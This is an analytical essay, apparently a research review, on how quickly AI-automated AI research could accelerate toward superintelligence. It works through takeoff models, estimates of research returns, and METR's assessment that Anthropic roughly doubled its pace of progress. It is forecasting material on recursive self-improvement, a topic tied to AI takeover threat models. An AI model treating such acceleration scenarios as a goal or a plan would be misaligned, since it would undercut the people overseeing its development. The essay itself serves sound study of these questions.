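Tricks like these support the main reply to the last-task argument, which is that people won't suddenly go from indispensable to unnecessary. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people will be adding only modestly to a process's output just before it stops needing them, because AI will first do the last task badly, then passably, and then better than people. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he described total output at this stage as x + y, where x is people's contribution and y is AI's, which grows faster.

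Suppose AI contributes a tenth as much as people to the last task and its contribution doubles every six months. If the human contribution stays at 1, the total is 1.1 at the start, 1.4 after one year, 2.6 after two and 7.4 after three. AI's contribution overtakes people's after about 20 months, with no sudden change in the total's growth. The METR exercise suggests a similarly smooth path. If the exponent of 0.39 held and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace of work would double about every nine months.

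Smooth progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it, but the mountain is still steep. The article reviews Tom Davidson's model, which predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and would be significantly superhuman within another year.

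Suppose AI took over research tasks at the same steady rate, about 27 percentage points a year. By the simple formula, research would go 1.25 times as fast at the start and 10 times as fast after a little over two and a half years. AI would take over the last 10% of tasks in another four and a half months, and the pace would climb from 10 times until something else limited it. So steady automation can produce a sudden acceleration at the end. But if the last tasks are harder, the remaining share might halve every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and the pace would then only double each year. The argument depends on which of these is closer to the truth, and the workshop participants couldn't agree. Toner and colleagues observed that people who expect fast progress think AI will soon overcome a given bottleneck, while skeptics expect each success to lead to another obstacle.

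A gradual handover is also less likely where a poor attempt is worse than none. If a research project has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of its projects. At 99% it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. A company might keep people in charge of such projects until AI was reliable enough, and then hand over many of them within a few months. If the work were easy to check, the company could start earlier and hand over projects more gradually.

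Christiano himself thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day began to. For example, a company might require a person to approve every large experiment long after its AI systems had become better than people at choosing experiments. The systems would keep improving in the meantime, and the company could remove the bottleneck in an afternoon by changing the rule.

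## Whether faster research keeps speeding itself up

Removing a bottleneck speeds up research once. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, ten years' worth of progress would take a year. A takeoff of months needs either a larger jump or gains that compound, with each improvement in AI making the next one quicker to find. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so whether research keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

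### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that a company's hardware is fixed and AI does all of its research. Let A be software efficiency and L research labor, both as multiples of their starting values. Then

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

where λ is the parallelization exponent and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, the same researchers make progress half as fast once software is four times as efficient. But software that is twice as efficient also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in step with A. Replacing L with A gives

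growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer. The table shows the total time needed if the first doubling takes a month.

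| r | 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.4 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 1 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 6.2 months | 17 months | 64 months |

How long the first few doublings take depends much more on the starting pace than on r. Twenty doublings could take less than a year or more than five years, depending on r. If r stayed at 1.2, any number of doublings would fit within 15 months, and efficiency would become infinite. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1.

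λ also has to reflect anything else that makes extra labor less useful. If a shortage of chips for experiments halves the exponent on labor, λ drops to 0.3, and r drops from 1.2 to 0.6. A ceiling on parallel work of the kind Trammell describes would lower it further.

In this simple version, only the number of researchers grows. They never get better or faster.

### Estimates of r

One can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research behind it grew. Eth and Davidson use estimates by Epoch AI, whose median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, meaning that efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research. The estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.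 Preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1.

The data behind this conclusion are weak. Even for image recognition, the estimate's 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both acceleration and slowdown. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, although their average quality may have changed. It also measured the efficiency of training, while the argument about running more copies depends on the efficiency of finished models. As with the estimates of λ, some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips.

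The choice of data can also reverse the answer. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, which gives an r of 1.4. OpenAI measured efficiency at one fixed level of performance and found the 16-month doubling time mentioned earlier. With the same growth in researchers, that would lower r to 0.8.

### A simulation of the first year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate the scenario from Forethought's 2024 interviews, with 30 AI copies for each researcher, all 30 times as fast. Unlike in the interviews, the company's computing power stays fixed. The simulation draws its three main inputs at random from wide ranges:

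- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits. r falls steadily along the way and reaches zero at the limit.

Estimates of the initial speed-up from several methods mostly fall between 10 and 28 times. One method uses λ = 0.6 and an exponent of 0.5 on labor, so 30 times as many researchers make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. The total is 15 times, and faster thinking contributes more to it than the larger number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

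The third input is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose training the first such system would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They also guess how far software could surpass the brain, for example by training only on relevant material.

Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that the company would make at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 40% chance that it would do so within four months. The chance of at least ten years of progress within one year is about 20%. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Because they attribute half of that pace to growing computing power, six years of software progress alone count as three years of overall progress.

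Compounding matters less to the 60% figure than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in ability as well as efficiency, so six years of software progress is 24 doublings. At 8 times the recent pace, these would take nine months even if the pace never rose again. With r = 1.2 and the exponents above, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last. This shortens the nine months to just over six, and the approaching limits would cancel some of that gain. So at the median settings, the initial jump is enough to fit three years of progress into one. Fitting ten years into one would require sustained acceleration or a much larger jump.

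### Turning better researchers into more copies

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for r is the result of several adjustments to the estimate for image recognition.

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability of newly trained models | 2.8 |
| Count improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in experiment compute | 3 |
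| Allow for a fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The largest upward adjustment is for ability. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many AI researchers a company can run, so they have to convert better researchers into an equivalent number of copies. They count an improvement in ability as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

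When training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a more capable model. They count this improvement as about one and a half doublings in the number of copies. The company can also run the model on less computing power, which adds another half, for a total of two doublings. Most of the growth in their takeoff model therefore comes from better researchers. Their evidence is thin, since small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If more efficient training counted as only one doubling, the same adjustments would leave r at 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

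One objection to the conversion is that perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could do what one far better researcher can. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a much more natural unit than parallel workers.

The calculation can work even if a crowd of researchers can't match a genius. It assumes only that a small step in ability is worth some number of extra researchers, and that later steps speed up research by the same factor. Suppose one step is worth having four times as many researchers. With an exponent of 0.3, that makes research 1.5 times as fast. Six such steps make it 12 times as fast, which in the model is equivalent to having 4,096 times as many copies. Actually running that many copies might speed up research much less, because they would run out of separate work to do, but this doesn't matter if each step in ability keeps multiplying the pace by 1.5.

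As with taste, the steps could be worth more or less than this beyond the human range. Much better researchers might easily find many ideas that people could never have found, and the rate at which ideas became harder for people to find would then be a poor guide. But they may have to wait for the same experiments as people do. The uncertainty matters most for forecasts of ten years of progress in one year, because those forecasts depend on acceleration continuing well beyond human ability.

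### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model starts earlier, when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff, and follows progress to superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of getting from the first milestone to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to the 30% and 60% mentioned earlier, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because companies could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

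In this model, quality matters most because extra coders soon have to wait for experiments. But with Lifland's original settings, better taste is not quite enough to make progress accelerate by itself. The project's earlier model, which it built for the AI 2027 scenario, showed stronger acceleration, with each doubling of research speed taking about 70% as long as the last. Only 17% of the newer model's simulations accelerate that strongly.

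Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that superintelligence is ten years of progress beyond their starting point, which is similar to automated coding. Their 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year is therefore close to the AI Futures Model's 26%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams took some of their inputs from small surveys by the same forecasters. If software progress doesn't accelerate, it would fade in Davidson and Houlden's model, which holds computing power fixed. The AI Futures Model lets the company keep adding chips, which might still produce superintelligence a few years later.

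The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026 changed its forecasts of when takeoff starts more clearly than its forecasts of how long takeoff lasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also made Kokotajlo's predicted takeoff slightly faster. In August the project began to simulate the training runs that a company needs before it can use new methods, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

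But Lifland also raised his estimates of how fast AI taste improves and of how much better the top researchers are than the median. With everything else unchanged, these two revisions make each doubling from taste alone take about 6% longer than the last, instead of 20%. A small further change could make each doubling shorter than the last. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, instead allowed for a one-in-four chance that steps missing from the model would make takeoff last at least six months.

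The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This was a large change even for Kokotajlo, who had expected that milestone soonest but had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Forecasts of the start date can depend heavily on a single assumption. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the setting for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The August version depends less on that setting because it also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers.

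### Acceleration that fizzles out

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration without converting AI ability into a number of copies. Progress accelerates on fixed inputs if

return to research × effort gained from abler AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is 1. Effort must then double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace constant. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so acceleration requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

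Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably an overestimate. Total research effort would also have risen by less than engineers' productivity, because it depends on chips as well.

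This suggests that progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, but is close to the threshold for doing so. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as one cited estimate suggests, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, the figure would have been 15% per point.

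In a second calculation, whether progress accelerates by itself depends heavily on the share of research spending that goes toward running AI researchers. Older data suggest that one more point of ability adds about as much research effort as running 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the AI researchers' share of spending gives the gain in total research effort. At 30%, AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending before progress accelerated by itself, and at 15%, even all of it would barely be enough. With hardware fixed, AI quality again matters most, because research effort rises from one round to the next as the AI improves. The calculation doesn't treat thinking speed separately.

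Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some kinds of research than others, which could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that process adds almost nothing. A spurt can also end because a process reaches its limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

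AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, so its ability at such work could improve quickly while skills that are harder to judge improve slowly. METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun provide some evidence of this pattern. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain but kept finding more.

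Progress on fixed hardware could also stall if new algorithms help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note, however, that researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even if software progress fizzles on fixed hardware, the takeoff might continue. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this process to be slower.

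## How much AI has sped up research at AI companies so far

Forecasts of compounding depend heavily on how much AI already helps with research. For a long time, almost all the evidence came from what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to a large amount of internal data, and in November METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

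### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training methods, computing power, staff numbers and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

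The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

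The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Including the newest internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

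News reports left out that METR's finding covers only tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, described the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Progress on tasks with clear answers can overstate progress on real work. In another study, listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code that passed a benchmark's tests. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks in its index, which makes further progress harder to measure.

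METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A later statement from Anthropic fits the point about compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the company said in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 operations each, and many had used considerably less. A reply to the post noted that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more.

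Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's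 work.

METR's judgment deserves some weight because its staff saw the redacted evidence and had not expected much acceleration. But publishing all of that evidence might not have settled the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

### How close Anthropic was to its own threshold

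Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. METR's estimate of the pace is therefore very close to this threshold.

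METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic described its position in August. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's report said the speed-up from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

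The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because a rule depends on it, and the data can't distinguish the two values. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### A late start with reasoning models

The faster pace could have little to do with AI doing research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, after the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to think through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024 but did in late 2025, by about the same factor.

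In nostalgebraist's analysis, the pace of model improvement doubled only once at each company, at different times. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. If reasoning models had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as in 2023.

This is a serious objection to the published evidence. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high, and it partly agrees with nostalgebraist that non-AI factors helped in late 2025. But METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI was behind most of the acceleration by October 2026. The trend in Anthropic's scores could help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's scores rose at a roughly constant rate after the break in 2024. If Anthropic's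 do the same, reasoning training is enough to explain them, but if the pace keeps rising as the models improve, AI assistance becomes the more likely cause.

Pretraining loss could provide another check. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so a late start with reasoning training wouldn't affect it. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own in December (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss has fallen over time at both companies. If Anthropic's loss began falling faster as AI took on more of the research, reasoning training could not be the whole explanation.

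### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right and AI has doubled the pace of progress, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Researchers improve algorithms, but part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which they don't speed up. If q is the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms, and algorithms now improve s times as fast, then

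overall pace = q × s + (1 − q)

For the overall pace to be 2, s must be 3 if algorithms account for half of progress, and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

Cotra estimates how much labor must increase to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of s. She uses the simplest production function, with exponents of 0.5 on labor and experiment compute. If the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by a factor of s², or 4 to 9.

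Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff were saying informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate.

The last step can grow quickly. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to double every six months and now improves 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes about 6 times the labor. After four months, algorithms are one doubling ahead of where they would have been. If each extra doubling doubles the labor needed to keep up that pace, researchers now need to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. After a full year, they would need to be about 50 times as productive, far more than anyone at Anthropic reports. So Cotra's figure of 10 makes sense only if AI has been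 the main cause for just a few months, if ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than in this example, or if something besides labor has also increased.

Cotra stresses that a factor of 10 is like every researcher thinking, reading, talking and typing ten times as fast, rather than each becoming a team of ten. Ryan Greenblatt had called this measure serial labor acceleration in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026). It is the factor by which a company would have to speed up all its employees, in everything they do, to achieve as much without AI as they now achieve with it. Because extra speed is worth more than extra staff, Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

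Greenblatt's version of the calculation uses an exponent of 0.55 on labor and attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms. Doubling the overall pace would then require a serial labor acceleration of 5.3x, ignoring that the work gets harder over time. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and using either would change the required acceleration a lot.

| Exponent on labor | Labor needed if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | Labor needed if they supply half |
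|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 39 times |

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters about as much. With Greenblatt's preferred values, progress at 1.3 times the normal pace requires only twice the labor, while progress at 3 times the normal pace requires 12 times as much. METR's finding is consistent with either a twofold or a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

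Cotra writes in the subtitle that naively extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, if it compounds. The inference about researchers doesn't depend on the acceleration continuing, because it concerns what has already happened.

### More chips for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI changed the amount of labor but not the trend in the supply of experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers this unlikely. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips.

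Suppose that AI makes the researchers K times as productive, and that each extra chip costs the same as the last. In Tadepalli's model, the company does best by also using K times as much experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, progress in algorithms then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, divides the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI between labor and compute. Measured in doublings, labor contributes 55% of that share and compute 45%. This means 44 percentage points come from AI's effect on labor and 36 from the extra chips. The other 20% of the acceleration remains unexplained.

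METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiment compute remains a possible cause. The interviews also suggest that chips had become more valuable. One researcher told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that ideas and compute were the only bottlenecks left, because writing code no longer was one.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the price of chips is constant. Anthropic has to buy more of them in a tight market or take them from training runs and customers. Todd's figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* show its revenue growing about tenfold a year, so turning away customers would have been costly. But Tadepalli calculates that for AI to get 80% of the credit, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling in the number used,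 which is steep even for a company short of chips. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research, but for this to raise AI's share to 80%, it would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

Tadepalli and METR may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic moved chips into research because AI had made researchers more productive, then AI caused both the extra labor and the extra experiments, in the sense that neither would have existed without it. Tadepalli's division shows what would happen if the company could not get more chips. For example, a law that restricted experiment compute would slow research much more than METR's 80% suggests, and Tadepalli favors such rules for this reason.

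The argument also changes Cotra's estimate of how much faster researchers have become. If experiment compute grew as much as labor, researchers would need to be only 2.5 times as productive, rather than about 6 times, for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. The growing difficulty of the work would still push the figure up, but ten days of work per calendar day would no longer be the natural conclusion. Figures for how Anthropic divided its chips between training and experiments before and after October 2025 would show how much experiment compute grew.

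### What employees say about their own productivity

Self-reports from Anthropic seem to support the higher estimates. On LessWrong, wunan discusses an earlier system card in which heavy users of Claude reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, and the median answer was 4x. By November, the informal figure was 12x.

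The answers are hard to use because "productivity" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week, and AI helps produce extra tests, charts and side analyses that would have taken another 120 hours by hand. Doing all of this work without AI would take 160 hours, so the researcher may honestly report a fourfold gain. But suppose the extras were worth only 20 hours of the researcher's own time, and the researcher would not have done most of them without AI. The week was then worth 60 hours of unaided work, and the serial labor acceleration is 1.5.

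Greenblatt thought something like this had happened with the fourfold figure. If that figure had really referred to serial labor acceleration, overall progress would have been about 1.75 times as fast, and Greenblatt would have halved an estimate of five years until AI matched human researchers. Greenblatt's own guess for April was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55, which would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast.

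Anthropic had also claimed that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift of around 40 times, about ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt doubted this. In the table above, a figure that high requires the lowest exponent on labor, with algorithms supplying only half of progress. Seven months later, METR estimated that progress had doubled while staff reported an uplift of about 12 times, although the later reports may not measure the same thing as the March poll.

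Surveys can also be unreliable because of poor design or reporting errors. In May 2026, a METR review found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk (METR, 2026). The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no.

METR had particular reason to be wary because it had once compared such impressions with measurements. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took about 20% longer with it. Because the tools of that period were far weaker than today's, the developers' error is now more relevant than the slowdown itself. They overestimated the effect of AI by a factor of about 1.4, and dividing 12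 by 1.4 still leaves more than 8. A large gap between self-reports and reality at Anthropic would require either a much bigger bias than in 2025 or employees answering a different question from the one Greenblatt cares about.

In August 2025, METR began an updated version of the trial with newer tools and more developers. By February 2026 it had concluded that the new data were unreliable, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the largest benefit from AI were presumably the most reluctant, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Task times also became hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once.

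### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies for research.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and that coding and their other work combine like labor and compute in the simplest production function. If AI helps only with code, the speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

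The estimated speed-up in research hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, because researchers can change how they spend their time. If extra code is a poor substitute for thinking, they will stop coding sooner, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to have produced eight times as much code. A smaller improvement would explain the same output if code is a good substitute, because researchers would then spend most of the day coding.

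| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Speed-up of coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The estimate depends more on the assumption that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time. If it took up only 30%, eight times the code implies a speed-up of 1.9.

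The speed-up is also smaller if AI makes code longer or if some of the extra code has little value. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If we assume 1.8, near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4 and the researcher's speed-up to 2.1. People also have AI write things they wouldn't have written themselves, such as a polished tool for a job they will do twice. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might be nearly worthless. Researchers would then be only 1.6 times as fast.

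Redwood Research made the same point about the share of code that AI writes. It guessed that having AI write 90% of a company's code makes engineers less than twice as productive, rather than ten times, because so much of the code has little value.

Kwa settled on a speed-up of around 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.4 times as fast. Faster coding could therefore explain a little under half of the acceleration that METR later estimated, before counting any help AI gives with designing experiments or interpreting results. The coding figures also date from a few months earlier, when the models were weaker.

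### How much research AI leads

A company can also measure the share of research that AI performs, without converting it into a speed. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing this share regularly, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It included a snapshot of all three at Anthropic. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the data on AI-led research that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. By this measure, people still led most of the research in autumn 2026, which fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important work by itself.

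The share helps track automation, but it doesn't translate directly into speed. A company could hand half of its projects to AI and gain little if those were the less important half. People could also lead every project and still work several times as fast because agents carry out their plans. Outside evaluators would have to check how the company decides who led a piece of work, and Anthropic says it plans to give several organizations the access to do that. During METR's visit, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

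Researchers can look for a speed-up by counting discoveries, without having to determine who did what. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. These records measure results, not effort, and no company can redact them. But a rise could also come from more people searching or more money for chips, and a count treats minor and major discoveries alike. Public records also omit the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for takeoff.

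### Quality, number and speed

Serial labor acceleration measures all help from AI as an equivalent increase in researchers' speed. A factor of 10 could come from agents that finish each step sooner, many agents working in parallel, or better decisions about what to try. At a parallelization exponent of 0.5, giving each researcher a hundred ordinary assistants would have the same effect as making each researcher ten times as fast.

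The interviews suggest that trying more ideas at once has mattered a great deal, and coding has clearly become faster too. There is less sign that AI has improved the most important decisions. Anthropic's test of research judgment found that Claude usually did worse than researchers who had chosen well. None of the published figures shows how much of the total speed-up came from more parallel work, faster coding or better decisions, although each has different limits.

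A company could separate the effects of AI's capability, speed and number of copies by restricting the AI that randomly chosen teams can use. One group would use last year's model, another would use the current model at a fraction of its speed, and a third could run only two agents at a time. After a few months, the company would compare how much each group had improved its algorithms, given the same supply of chips. Few companies would want to slow down their researchers while competing with other companies, and METR's experience with software developers suggests that many researchers would refuse to take part.
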